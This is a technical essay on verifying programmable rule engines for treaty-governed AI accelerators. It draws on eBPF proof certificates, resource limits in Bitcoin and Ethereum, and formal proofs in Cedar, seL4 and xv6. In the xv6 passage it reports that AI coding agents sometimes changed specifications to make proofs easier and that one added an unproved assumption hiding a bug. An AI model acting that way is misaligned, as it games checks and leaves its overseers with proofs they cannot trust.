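Verification can become more precise without a more sophisticated verifier if someone else does the difficult reasoning and gives the kernel a proof to check. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this idea, *proof-carrying code*, in the 1990s. It works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su applied it to Linux in 2025 with the eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF. When the verifier cannot show that an operation is safe, BCF writes a formula that combines the facts the verifier has established about the path with the claim that the operation is unsafe. In the buffer example, the formula requires *u* to be between 0 and 800 and *u* + (800 − *u*) to be greater than 800. If no value of *u* makes the formula true, the operation is safe.

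The kernel pauses and sends the formula to an ordinary program outside it, a *solver*, which looks for a proof that the formula can never be true. For the buffer example, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Twenty steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Four show that *u* cancels out, so the second write can end no later than byte 800, and the remaining nine use this to contradict the claim that the operation is unsafe. The kernel checks each step and, if all of them hold, lets the verifier continue. Yalu Cai and Santosh Nagarakatte built a variant in which the compiler prepares the proofs in advance. Together, the two systems can get the verifier to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

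The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, because a wrong proof should fail the check. It does have to trust the proof checker, which in BCF is about 5,000 lines of C. Cai and colleagues set out to write a formal description of that checker and found 13 bugs, or about 2.6 for every thousand lines:

- One bug let certain steps through unchecked. The checker read the step and accepted its conclusion, whatever it was.
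- Six were rules of reasoning that are not valid, or that the code applied wrongly.
- Four were missing checks on the inputs to a rule.
- Two were memory errors, one of which wrote past the end of an array.

One of the invalid rules simplifies a comparison between two products that share a factor, which is correct for ordinary integers but ignores overflow. Signed 8-bit numbers stop at 127, so 64 × 2 becomes −128. A comparison that should be false then becomes true, and the checker accepts a false equation. Because a proof of one false statement can be extended to prove any other, Cai and colleagues could build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted as proof that any operation at all was safe. They confirmed that forged certificates also worked in a running kernel.

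The unchecked steps are perhaps the more worrying case because they were in constant use, making up 7.2% of the steps in the proofs from BCF's own evaluation. Those proofs came from an honest solver and were correct, so accepting them without checking always gave the right answer, and normal use would not have revealed the bug.

BCF was a set of research patches to Linux 6.19, so these bugs did not put ordinary Linux machines at risk. The checker's only purpose was to let the kernel accept more safe programs, but a malicious user could have used it to load an unsafe one.

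Cai and colleagues then wrote a replacement, Keel, with a proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula can never be true. They wrote the checker's logic in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and then proved that a C version follows that logic, makes no memory errors and uses time and memory in proportion to its input. The C version has about 6,600 lines, more than the checker it replaces, and the two proofs that connect it to the Lean version have about 65,000. The team used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the proofs, but Lean checks every proof, so the result does not depend on the AI tools being right.

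Keel also checks certificates faster inside the kernel, 1.3 times as fast overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4%, though most certificates take 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker. It uses more memory, 13 kilobytes against 10 for a typical certificate. The two checkers gave the same answers on 1,588 program files from real projects, accepting 1,226 and rejecting 362. Keel also rejected the forged certificates.

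Keel is also easier to extend. It keeps 164 rules for simplifying formulas in a table, separate from the code that applies them, so a developer can add a rule by proving it correct, without changing that code. The team added 13 new rules, with a median of 35 lines of Lean each.

Most of what Keel leaves in the trusted computing base is the verifier. The verifier still determines when a proof is needed and generates the formula to be proved, so if the formula is wrong, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong thing. Cai and colleagues also list as trusted their definition of computer arithmetic, their model of C, their description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Lean's own proof checker must also be trusted. The proof covers 6,600 lines but relies on a verifier of about 28,000 lines, parts of which other researchers have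 proved correct.

### What carries over to a chip

A governed chip would differ from Linux in who can submit programs. Linux began by allowing ordinary users to load some eBPF programs, but most distributions now restrict this to administrators because of past vulnerabilities in the verifier. A governed chip would accept only programs that enough signers had approved, so an outsider would have to forge or steal signatures to get one accepted.

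A rogue signer could still submit a malicious rule program, but the other signers would have time to examine it before signing and could run any checker on their own computers. If they all used the same checker as the chip, one soundness flaw would fool them all, so they would do better to use several independently written checkers.

Another option is to do all the checking before signing and leave the checker off the chip. Lim and Han discuss a similar proposal for Linux, which would rely on the Rust compiler to catch memory errors and load only programs signed by a trusted party. They object that this only moves the trust to Rust's code base, which has about 1.6 million lines, and that attackers have abused a similar signature scheme for drivers.

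If any three of five governments can approve a rule for a chip, the other two may have unresolved concerns, and the chip's owner may have had no say. A checker on the chip protects them because it can reject a program that would read the owner's models, even if the program has every required signature.

Restricting the authors does much less about runtime flaws, because an honest program can trigger many of them. Chen and colleagues describe three:

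- When the kernel ran out of memory while removing a program, its recovery code put back a reference to an object that it was about to delete.
- Code that deleted an entry from a map took a lock without allowing for hardware interrupts, so an interrupt at the wrong moment could freeze the machine.
- A program shortened a network packet, which is a normal thing to do, and the kernel crashed because it assumed that the packet was in a different kind of memory.

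A chip's firmware could have the same bugs. It might replace a list of approved keys while a rule was reading it, or run out of memory halfway through installing an update. These bugs can also occur with a plain parameter file, so they are a reason to keep the runtime small whatever the format. Linux's runtime is large because its helper functions give programs access to so much of the kernel. A rule that only compares finished measurements needs just a handful of functions that each return a number.

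Such a rule also needs a much simpler checker, because most of the verifier's difficult work concerns memory addresses. If a rule program receives its inputs as numbers and cannot refer to memory, there is no buffer to overrun, and the [0, 1600] problem does not arise. The checker then only has to make sure that the program finishes and that its arithmetic does not overflow.

A chip can also check programs while they run, because a rule might run only once a second. Linux avoids such checks because eBPF programs may handle every packet on a busy network. Lim and colleagues tested a run-time check that alters each memory address just before use so that it always falls inside the program's own area. The check blocked two published attacks that exploited verifier flaws, and it slowed web servers by at most 10%. A later version by the same group had an overhead of at most 4%. For a rule, redirecting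 a bad address would be the wrong response, because the program would continue with the wrong data and might return the wrong decision. The chip should instead stop the program and treat the rule as failed, and the designers have to decide in advance what happens next.

The chip could probably also interpret the bytecode instead of compiling it, which would remove a component that accounted for 8% of the flaws. Lim and Han note that most distributions disable eBPF's interpreter on common processors because of its vulnerabilities, but an interpreter for a language without memory addresses would be much smaller than eBPF's.

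These savings disappear if the signers want to update the measuring code, and being able to update it was the best argument for a programmable engine. A program that measures pretraining loss or tracks a model's operation total has to read large amounts of the accelerator's memory and traffic, so it needs addresses and buffers. People writing such programs would run into the same rejections as eBPF programmers and ask for a more precise checker. On a chip, that requires new firmware, which the separate rule format was supposed to avoid.

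Proof certificates are one possible solution, because the signers could attach a proof to each measuring program without changing the checker on the chip. BCF's 13 bugs suggest that this is only worth doing if the proof checker itself comes with a proof, as Keel does. The part that writes the formulas would also need a proof, and nobody has yet proved all of that part for Linux.

Rejections would also cause a problem that Linux users mostly don't face. Suppose a treaty lowers a limit and the signers send out a new rule program. Chips with recent firmware accept it, but chips with an older, less precise checker reject it and keep enforcing the old limit. The chips now enforce different limits even though nobody has cheated. The signers can prevent this by running each new program through the checker from every firmware version still in use before they sign it, but each improvement to the checker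 adds another version to test.

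## Bounding the time and memory a rule can use

A rule program can pass its checks on one chip and fail them on another. It can also pass its checks and then take too long to run. Suppose a chip runs its rule to check whether it may send a block of data to another chip, and the rule doesn't finish. If the chip waits, paid work stalls, and because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly, thousands of others soon stall too. If the chip stops waiting, it needs a default. It can *fail closed*, which means refusing to continue, or *fail open*, which means continuing as if the rule had allowed the transfer.

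An owner can get around a rule that fails open just by making its evaluation slow. Failing closed prevents this, but it lets anyone who can slow the evaluation switch the chip off, and an honest mistake in one rule could halt every data centre that uses it at about the same time.

Petrie and Aarne choose to fail closed in the simplest case, where a chip that has run too long without a licence stops. They also discuss a *baseline ruleset*, a fallback that slows the accelerator without stopping it and that no later update can revoke. A more generous fallback protects the owner better but leaves the signers less power. A compromise is a grace period, in which the chip relies on its last decision for, say, an hour and then stops. An hour is about 0.35% of a twelve-day training run, so a cheat gains little, provided the chip counts these failures and doesn't grant a fresh hour each time.

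### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can correctly determine, for every rule program, whether it always finishes. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D loops forever if H's output is "it stops", and stops if H's output is "it never stops". When D receives its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H can't exist.

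In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on what a program computes. No tool can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. One example is the property of never approving a training run above the limit.

Both theorems apply to *Turing-complete* languages, which can express any computation given enough time and memory. A chip designer can avoid their limits by bounding how long a program runs or by restricting the language. Whether a program finishes within a million steps on a particular input can be checked by running it for that long. Checking this for all inputs is also decidable, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in a million steps, but it may take impossibly long. In a sufficiently restricted language, every program stops. If every jump goes forwards, for example,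 a program of 500 instructions ends after at most 500 steps.

A *total* program is one that always stops. *Safe and Efficient Remote Application Code Execution on Disaggregated NVM Storage* (2020), which considers eBPF as a way to run code on storage devices, points out that this guarantee isn't enough in practice, since a total program may still take a very long time.

### Languages without loops

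Bitcoin's Script language has had no loops since Bitcoin began. Each payment carries a short Script program that sets the conditions for spending the money. Every computer that fully checks the Bitcoin ledger has to run these programs, so an endless one would stall all of those computers.

Cedar, which Amazon released in 2023 for deciding who may do what in an application, also has no loops, and Amazon has published proofs of some of its properties. Datalog, an older family of logic languages, allows rules that refer to themselves, but a rule can only combine values that already exist, so evaluation eventually runs out of new conclusions and stops. This may take a long time, because a rule that relates three devices in a cluster of 1,000 may have to consider a billion combinations.

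Rule languages that people call safe because they are "not Turing-complete" can still let a short program use a huge amount of memory. Bitcoin's Script is an example. In August 2010, Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, disabled a batch of Script's instructions in a single change, including OP_CAT, which joins two values end to end. *BIP 347*, a proposal to restore OP_CAT (Heilman and Sabouri, 2023), repeats what it calls the folklore about its removal, which is that a script could start with one byte and repeatedly copy the value and join the copy to the original. Forty rounds would need only about 80 instructions but would produce a value of more than a terabyte.

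Heilman and Sabouri add that the script would have failed on its thirteenth round, because Bitcoin already limited each value to 5,000 bytes. That limit was enough to protect memory, and removing the instruction took away abilities that Bitcoin's developers are still trying to restore.

Another disabled instruction, which shifts a number to the left, could crash Bitcoin's software. Russell and Moik (2025), in *Restoration of disabled script functionality (Tapscript v2)*, attribute that vulnerability to excessive computing time. A third flaw from the same summer had nothing to do with time or memory. Bitcoin ran the spender's script and the recipient's conditions as one program, and one instruction could end that program early with a result of "valid". A spender could use it to skip the signature check and take somebody else's coins, even though the program was short and always stopped.

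Script can still be slow. In its older form, each signature check may reprocess most of the transaction, so the work grows with the number of checks times the size of the transaction. In the forum thread *Great Consensus Cleanup Revival*, a Bitcoin developer reported that the worst block he could construct took about ten minutes to check on a modern laptop, which is the average time between blocks. In another developer's demonstration, a similar block took 29 minutes on an older server processor. An attacker would first need to prepare a number of special blocks, and doing so without risking his own money would cut the effect by about 40%.

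The proposed remedy limits each transaction to 2,500 of these signature checks. *Great Consensus Cleanup Revival* estimates that this would cut the worst-case time fortyfold, from ten minutes to about fifteen seconds. Earlier proposals would instead have disabled some of Script's functions, but they met resistance, according to *BIP 54*, because somebody might have money locked behind a script that used those functions. In July 2026, seven years after the first proposals, developers were still reviewing code for the limit in *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation* (2026). Signers of chip rules could tighten a limit more easily, because they could first replace every rule that exceeded it.

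### Limits checked before the program runs

Linux's original limit on eBPF was almost as simple as Bitcoin's. A program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no backward jumps. In 2019 developers relaxed the instruction limit for programs that administrators load. The eBPF verifier may now step through up to a million instructions across all the paths it explores, and it rejects any program it can't finish analysing within that budget. Ordinary users' programs are still limited to 4,096 instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. Also in 2019, developers allowed loops that the verifier can confirm will end.

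The verifier *unrolls* an ordinary loop, simulating every round in turn (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*). A loop of 100 rounds with 50 instructions in each uses 5,000 of the million-instruction limit. Nesting that loop inside another with 250 rounds brings the total to 1.25 million, so the verifier rejects the program, although a processor could run it in about a millisecond. Branches add to the total because each can double the number of paths, and twenty in a row can produce more than a million paths.

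The verifier skips a path if it has already approved an equivalent state at the same point in the program. This lets it check more code within its limit, but a mistake about what counts as equivalent can let unsafe code through. Most programs never come near the limit, according to the blog post *Did you know?* (2023), but the developers of Cilium regularly have to adjust their code to fit. Nested loops were still a problem when *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presented work on verifying loops without simulating each iteration.

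A more serious weakness is that the million-instruction limit applies to the instructions the verifier checks, not those the program runs. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that passed the verifier and then ran for 800 seconds while other parts of Linux waited for it. They nested calls to a helper function that repeats a piece of the program up to about eight million times. If each repetition takes a nanosecond, two nested calls can run for almost 20 hours and three for nearly 19,000 years. Jia and colleagues calculated that a more elaborate version would run for millions of years.

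Such a program does terminate, as the verifier guarantees. But years earlier, a reader commenting on LWN's *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (2018) objected that, for practical purposes, a program that ends after an hour is as unsafe as one that never ends.

### Meters that run alongside the program

A meter limits how long a rule can run without anyone having to predict its running time. The evaluator starts with a number, subtracts from it at every step and stops the rule when the number reaches zero. The language can therefore allow any kind of loop.

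Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, measures computation in units called *gas*. Each instruction uses a set amount of gas, and each block of transactions has a gas limit. If a program runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes its changes but still charges for the gas it used.

This only works if the price of each instruction matches the computing resources it uses. In September and October 2016, attackers filled Ethereum's blocks with instructions that cost little gas but made every computer on the network read from its disk. One of them, which looks up the size of another program, cost 20 gas, about as much as seven additions. During the attack, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) suggested charging at least 500 gas for such instructions. In October, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) asked the operators who assemble blocks to cut the gas limit to 500,000 as a stopgap while it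 prepared an upgrade with new prices. The upgrade raised the price of the lookup to 700 gas.

The new prices later became too low as well. Ethereum's data had grown, and Swende (2019) proposed another increase in *EIP-1884* because certain instructions, though unchanged, now used more resources. Finding one account takes eight or nine steps through a database, at effectively random positions (Ethereum Foundation, 2021). The price of reading one stored value rose from 50 gas to 200 in 2016, to 800 in 2019, and to 2,100 in 2021 for the first read in a transaction. *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes*, the proposal behind the 2021 increase, concluded that the 2016 increase hadn't been large enough.

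A governed chip would have a similar problem with an "on the list" check, because looking up a key takes longer in a list of a million approved devices than in a list of a thousand. The time counted for the check should therefore depend on the list's length, or the format should cap that length.

Some engines that run WebAssembly, a portable bytecode first designed for web browsers, have a simpler meter. One of them, Wasmtime, calls its units *fuel* and deducts one unit for most instructions. This suits arithmetic, but a program can also call functions outside itself, which use no fuel unless whoever supplies them deducts some. Jia and colleagues' 800-second program exploited a similar gap in eBPF by doing its time-consuming work inside a helper.

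Bitcoin's developers may add a meter even though Script has no loops. Russell and Moik (2026), in *BIP 440*, propose giving each transaction a computation budget in proportion to its size. The number of units an instruction uses depends on how many bytes it handles. Hashing uses 50 units a byte and a signature check uses 500,000. They built the most demanding scripts they could and tested them on 14 machines, including a Raspberry Pi. In February 2026 they raised the number of units for hashing and copying because of the results. Since the units used depend on length, anyone can prove in advance that many scripts will stay within the budget on every input.

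Stopping a program halfway can also do damage if it is holding a lock or has changed only some of the data it was supposed to change. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes a system that uses a timer to interrupt Linux extensions that run too long, but the timer can't interrupt code that is handling certain hardware interrupts. A chip rule that only returns a decision holds no locks and leaves no data partly changed, so stopping it is easy. Counting steps is still better than relying on a timer alone, because a rule's step count is the same on every chip, while its running time varies with clock speed and the processor's other work.

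| Method | What it adds to the trusted computing base | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| No loops (Bitcoin Script) | Caps on the size of values and on expensive instructions | A block that takes ten minutes or more to check |
| Limit checked before running (eBPF) | Analysis of every path, and code that decides which paths to skip | An accepted program that ran for 800 seconds |
| Meter (Ethereum gas) | Counter, price list, and code to stop cleanly | Cheap instructions with expensive effects, repriced three times |

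These methods can be combined. In a language with no loops and only fixed-size values, a chip can find the most resources any path can use by adding up an estimate for each operation in a single pass, which takes far less code than the eBPF verifier. A hardware timer can then catch cases where an estimate was wrong. Keel, the proof checker that Cai and colleagues wrote for Linux, limits its own time and memory with a counter for each. It deducts from them before every loop or allocation whose size depends on its input. If either counter runs out, Keel fails closed by rejecting the proof, so the only loss is that a safe program may not load.

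### A budget for the guarantee processor

How many steps a rule can take depends on how often the chip needs a decision. Under Petrie and Aarne's declaration scheme, each accelerator produces an estimated ten one-kilobyte descriptions a second, one for each *kernel* (a small GPU program, such as one matrix multiplication) it runs. A rule that checks every kernel therefore has at most 100 milliseconds for each one.

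The guarantee processor's target of 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power concerns matrix arithmetic, which splits into many parts that run at once. A rule runs one step after another, so the speed of a single core matters more. Assume one core at 1 gigahertz, an interpreter that needs ten clock cycles for each step, and a tenth of the core's time for the rule, with the rest left for logging and encryption. The budget is then:

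10^9 cycles a second ÷ 10 GPU kernels a second × 1/10 ÷ 10 cycles a step = 10^6 steps per GPU kernel

Reading the one-kilobyte description takes 128 of those steps, at eight bytes a step. The ten test rules need very different amounts of work:

| Rules | Work for one decision | Within a million steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Location, licence expiry, usage cap, cluster size | One or two comparisons | Yes, in a few dozen steps |
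| Communication partners, restriction by user | Search of a list of 100,000 keys | Yes, if the list is sorted; reading it from the top could use the whole budget |
| Training-compute cap, weights confined to approved devices | Sum of an operation log with 100,000 entries | Barely, at ten steps an entry |
| Evaluation before deployment | Comparison of a score; hash of the model | Yes for the comparison, no for the hash |
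| Ban on a class of workload | Weighted score of ten measurements, or a language model that reads the descriptions | Yes for the score, no for the language model |

Built-in code should check signatures, rather than the interpreter. A check took nearly 100 microseconds in the parser tests described earlier. On a guarantee processor five times slower, it would take about half a millisecond of the rule's ten. If the core ran at only 100 megahertz, the budget would shrink to 100,000 steps, still ample for the simple comparisons and a sorted list but not for adding up the operation log.

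Hashing the weights is slow because there is so much data. If each chip holds 100 gigabytes of weights and hashing takes ten cycles a byte, the core would need about 17 minutes to hash them, even if it did nothing else. The chip would need dedicated hashing hardware, and it should hash the weights only once, when the model loads.

The language model is even less feasible. A 1/192 share of a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second is about 5 × 10^12 operations a second. A model with ten billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10^10 operations for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and a one-kilobyte description might contain 300 tokens. Reading one description would take the guarantee processor's entire capacity for more than a second. Ten descriptions arrive every second, so the model could read at most about one in twelve.

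No single chip can check the whole cluster this way either. With 100,000 accelerators, the rule's ten million steps a second allow only ten steps per description, but reading one description takes 128. Cluster-wide rules therefore have to work from summaries such as the operation log.

Even merging an incoming log that lists a million sources, again at ten steps an entry, would take the rule's whole share of the core for a second. Chips send each other data far more often than once a second, so firmware or a dedicated circuit would have to do the merging. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of chips, which would shorten the log.

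The owner controls many of these quantities, including the number of chips in the cluster and the number of sources in the log. The training-compute rule just fits at 100,000 chips, so it would overrun at 200,000. If the rule failed open, an owner could escape the cap on large training runs by making the run larger, and if it failed closed, a lawful cluster would stop because it had grown. The signers can avoid both outcomes by fixing a maximum number of entries and calculating the time and memory the rule needs at that maximum. They can also apply the rule less often. Petrie and Aarne suggest running cluster-wide checks whenever the developer saves a snapshot of the weights, which could give the rule minutes to run instead of milliseconds.

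The time assigned to each step also needs to be based on the slowest guarantee processor still in service. A rule that meets its deadline on a new chip may miss it on one sold four years earlier, and the older chip's owner would discover the failure.

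## Proving the rule evaluator correct

A rule can meet its deadline on every chip in service and still return the wrong decision. Engineers usually look for wrong decisions by running the evaluator on examples. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing reaches only a tiny share of them, because even a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs.

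A machine-checked proof of software has three parts. The *specification* defines mathematically what the program should return for every input. The *implementation* is the program that runs. The *proof* is an argument that the two agree on every input, in steps small enough for a computer to check. The best-known programs for checking such proofs, called *proof assistants*, are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. As with the eBPF certificates, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

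For a governed chip, engineers could try to prove three different things:

- **The evaluator is correct.** For any policy and any inputs, it returns the decision that the definition of the rule format requires.
- **A policy has a stated property.** For example, this policy never approves a training run above 10^26 operations.
- **The whole device behaves.** Whatever the owner's software does, the accelerator stops at the limit.

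Whether the evaluator is correct, whether the policy is well written, and whether the chip enforces it are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. A correct evaluator applies a badly written policy exactly as written, and a good policy is useless if the accelerator can run without checking it.

### How Amazon built Cedar

Cedar, Amazon's loop-free language for deciding who may do what in an application, is the closest working model of a rule format backed by a proof. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. The *authorizer* allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does.

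*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team wrote most of Cedar twice. The proofs are about a short version in Lean, which serves as the specification. Customers run a longer version in Rust. No proof shows that the two versions agree. Instead, a testing tool generates millions of random policies and requests every day, runs them through both and reports any difference.

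| Part of Cedar | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Rust in production (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator, which checks policies for type errors before use | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |

The team considered running the Lean version directly, but Lean turns programs into C that would be hard to debug, and a flaw in Lean's compiler could introduce memory errors. Tools for proving Rust code correct were not yet good enough.

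The proofs show, among other things, that Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, that a matching forbid policy always overrides permit policies, that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, and that every function terminates. The properties of decisions took little work to prove, and most of the effort went into showing that a policy the validator accepts can never cause a type error.

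Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing found 21 more, six of which appeared when the tool printed a policy and parsed it back. Testing also missed at least nine bugs, including the endless loop, which a random input is extremely unlikely to trigger. It missed two of the nine because the generator did not systematically produce malformed policies, a third because the team had not tested malformed schemas (the files that describe an application's data), and three others because the team had not tested the parts of the software that contained them. Malformed input matters most for a chip, because attackers choose the bytes it receives, so a verified parser would fill the largest gap in Cedar's method.

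Some disagreements did not come from mistakes in the Rust code. In one case, the Lean version wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions gave different lengths for the same text, because length can mean the number of bytes, character codes or visible characters. The team dropped the length feature before release.

### What Cedar's designers gave up

Cedar's designers also wanted a computer to answer questions about policies, such as whether any intern could ever delete a file. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe expressiveness as in tension with speed, safety and this kind of analysis. They kept the language small enough that every policy translates into a formula that an algorithm can always decide.

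*Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023), a proposal to let a Cedar policy test every member of a list, shows most clearly what this choice rules out. Cedar's developers accepted it in November 2023, revised it, and rejected it in May 2024 after finding that even the revised version was not analysable. So a Cedar policy can't require every port number in a list supplied with the request to be at least 8000. For the same reason, a Cedar-like chip rule couldn't require every chip in a group to have stayed within its own allowance. It also couldn't add up an operation log, so the firmware would have to supply the total.

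Most of the ten test rules need only "less than" and "on the list", so they would fit in Cedar. The US performance-density test would fit too. Cedar has no division and can multiply only by constants, but a rule can test whether 100 × TPP is at least 592 × area instead of whether TPP divided by area is at least 5.92.

Cedar's treatment of errors would be more dangerous on a chip. A total of 10^26 doesn't fit in Cedar's 64-bit integers, so the signers would have to count in larger units, and a careless multiplication could still overflow. The authorizer ignores any policy that causes an error, including an overflow. If one policy permits all training and another forbids it when the total is too high, an overflow in the second policy would remove the cap. If a single policy instead permits training when the total is low enough, an overflow would stop the run. Cedar's proofs hold in both cases,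 because the authorizer does what its specification requires.

### Asking a solver about a policy

To catch that mistake, the signers need a proof about the policy. Amazon built Zelkova to answer questions of this kind about its cloud customers' access policies. To check that no outsider can read a file, for example, such a tool writes a formula that is true only when the policy allows the request and the requester is an outsider. The policy is safe if no values satisfy the formula. Any values a solver finds describe a request that breaks the property.

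*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that Amazon's systems call Zelkova a billion times a day. Zelkova's policy language is much simpler than Cedar's, with no nested expressions. Its translation into formulas is sound but not complete, so a finding of "no violation" is reliable, but the tool may report a violation that cannot happen. Nobody had given that translation a machine-checked proof.

For Cedar, Torlak built a translator and proved it sound and complete, though the solver is still trusted. The model took 158 hours and 2,239 lines, and the proof took 505 hours and 21,747 lines, about four months of working days in total. An earlier attempt with another proof tool had produced some 8,000 lines that covered only part of the language and were fragile and hard to reuse. Once the new translator was finished, modelling and proving five kinds of analysis took one working day. A demonstration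 tool built on these analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

Before approving a rule, each signing government could use this method with its own solver to confirm that the policy never approves a run over the agreed limit. The same method can compare two versions of a policy. It depends on a small language, though. For general bytecode, Rice's theorem rules out a tool that always finds the answer, so each program would need its own proof.

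### What proofs cost before and after AI

For years the standard example of proved systems software was seL4, a small operating-system kernel. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, reported about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years of work, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods. At the seL4-specific rate per line of C, a 2,000-line evaluator would take about two and a half person-years.

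An evaluator should be easier to prove correct than a kernel, because it runs one instruction at a time and doesn't manage devices or several processors. Researchers have verified interpreters for two bytecodes a chip designer might choose. Conrad Watt published one for WebAssembly in 2018, and his proofs exposed errors in the official specification. In 2022 Shenghao Yuan and colleagues derived a C interpreter for eBPF from a specification in Rocq, with a proof that a program cannot access memory outside its own. They built it for microcontrollers, which are a fair comparison for a guarantee processor.

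AI has since made proofs much easier to write. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that it could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human project manager. By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported that general coding agents gave better results in Rocq than systems built specially for proving. In September, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional direction from one researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of what remained to prove.

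That result was in mathematics, and its theorem fits on one line. The best evidence for systems software is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which verifies the kernel of xv6, a teaching operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who are at MIT, planned the proof, and Claude Code wrote it.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
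| Proof development | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools and methods | 102 days, including the framework |

Even if both researchers had worked on xv6 every day, they would have spent less than one person-year. The comparison is rough, because the MIT total includes generated files and proofs about several user programs. The xv6 proof also applies to the bytes of the finished kernel, so the C compiler is not in the trusted computing base. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. Whenever the researchers changed the kernel's source code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, so a chip maker might be able to update its proof for each firmware release.

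The xv6 theorem comes close to proving that a whole device behaves correctly. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the only output the modelled machine can produce is "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors, even if the power fails at any moment. However, the proof does not guarantee that the machine ever produces output, or that one process cannot learn another's data. A governed chip would need both guarantees, because otherwise a correctly licensed chip might freeze or a rule program might leak the owner's models.

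The researchers' hardest work was deciding what to prove. When they gave an agent an imprecise goal, it kept producing lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. Early in the project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make its proof easier, and one added an unproved assumption that hid a bug it had not noticed. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving power failures proved nothing about recovery, because it assumed that the machine started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but neither researcher had read that far.

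### A correct rule with a wrong count

Consider a two-line version of the cap on training runs:

```
total = sum of the counts in the operation log
allow if total < 10^26
```

The specification requires the rule to allow a run exactly when the true sum of the counts is below 10^26. Suppose the programmer stores the total in 12 bytes, the same size as each count in Petrie and Aarne's log. Twelve bytes hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28, so two entries of about 4 × 10^28 can overflow the total, which wraps around to zero and passes the rule's check. Tests with realistic logs would miss the bug because an honest chip would never report such a count, but someone with a stolen key could exploit it. An attempt to prove the rule correct fails at the first line, because the stored total is not always the true sum. The proof succeeds if the total has 16 bytes and the log has at most a million entries.

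The proof covers only what the rule does with the counts it receives, so it would remain valid even if the code that fills the log were wrong. For example, multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications and almost a billion additions. Many engineers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because hardware performs them together. If the counter does this but the treaty requires counting them separately, the log will contain about half the true number, and a cluster of 100,000 chips that should stop after about 12 days could run for about 23.

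Engineers could extend the proof to the counting code, but they would need a formal definition of an operation. If the person who writes the definition makes the same mistake, the proof that the counter matches the definition will still pass. Cedar's disagreement over text length suggests a better safeguard. Two governments could write counters independently from the treaty text and run both on the same workloads, which would immediately reveal a factor-of-two difference between their counts.

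The hardware can also differ from its description. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor design that could restore a memory permission another processor had just removed. They also found that the xv6 kernel relied on a setting that was on by default in its emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, but off in the specification. The kernel could therefore have failed on real machines that followed the specification. No software proof covers an attack in which the owner disturbs the chip's power supply to make it skip an instruction.

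Researchers have also begun to verify systems whose parts do not trust each other. In *Cerisier*, Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) note that earlier proofs about attestation covered one component at a time, such as the cryptography. They proved results for three complete small systems that combine trusted, untrusted and attested code, one of which includes a trusted sensor. A governed chip has roughly this structure, although their machine is a simplified model.

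### Does proof make expressive languages safe?

If two people working with AI agents can prove a kernel correct in 102 days, a chip designer could argue that the trade-off between expressiveness and security has largely disappeared. The designer would prove a general bytecode engine correct once, put it on the chip and let the signers write any rule they like.

This argument is fairly strong for the evaluator. A general bytecode can have a short definition, because a few dozen simple instructions are enough to express any computation. The specification for a proved interpreter of such a language might be no longer than Cedar's 897-line model. Rival governments can also rerun the proof check. Checking the whole xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, including 17 minutes to list every assumption it relies on.

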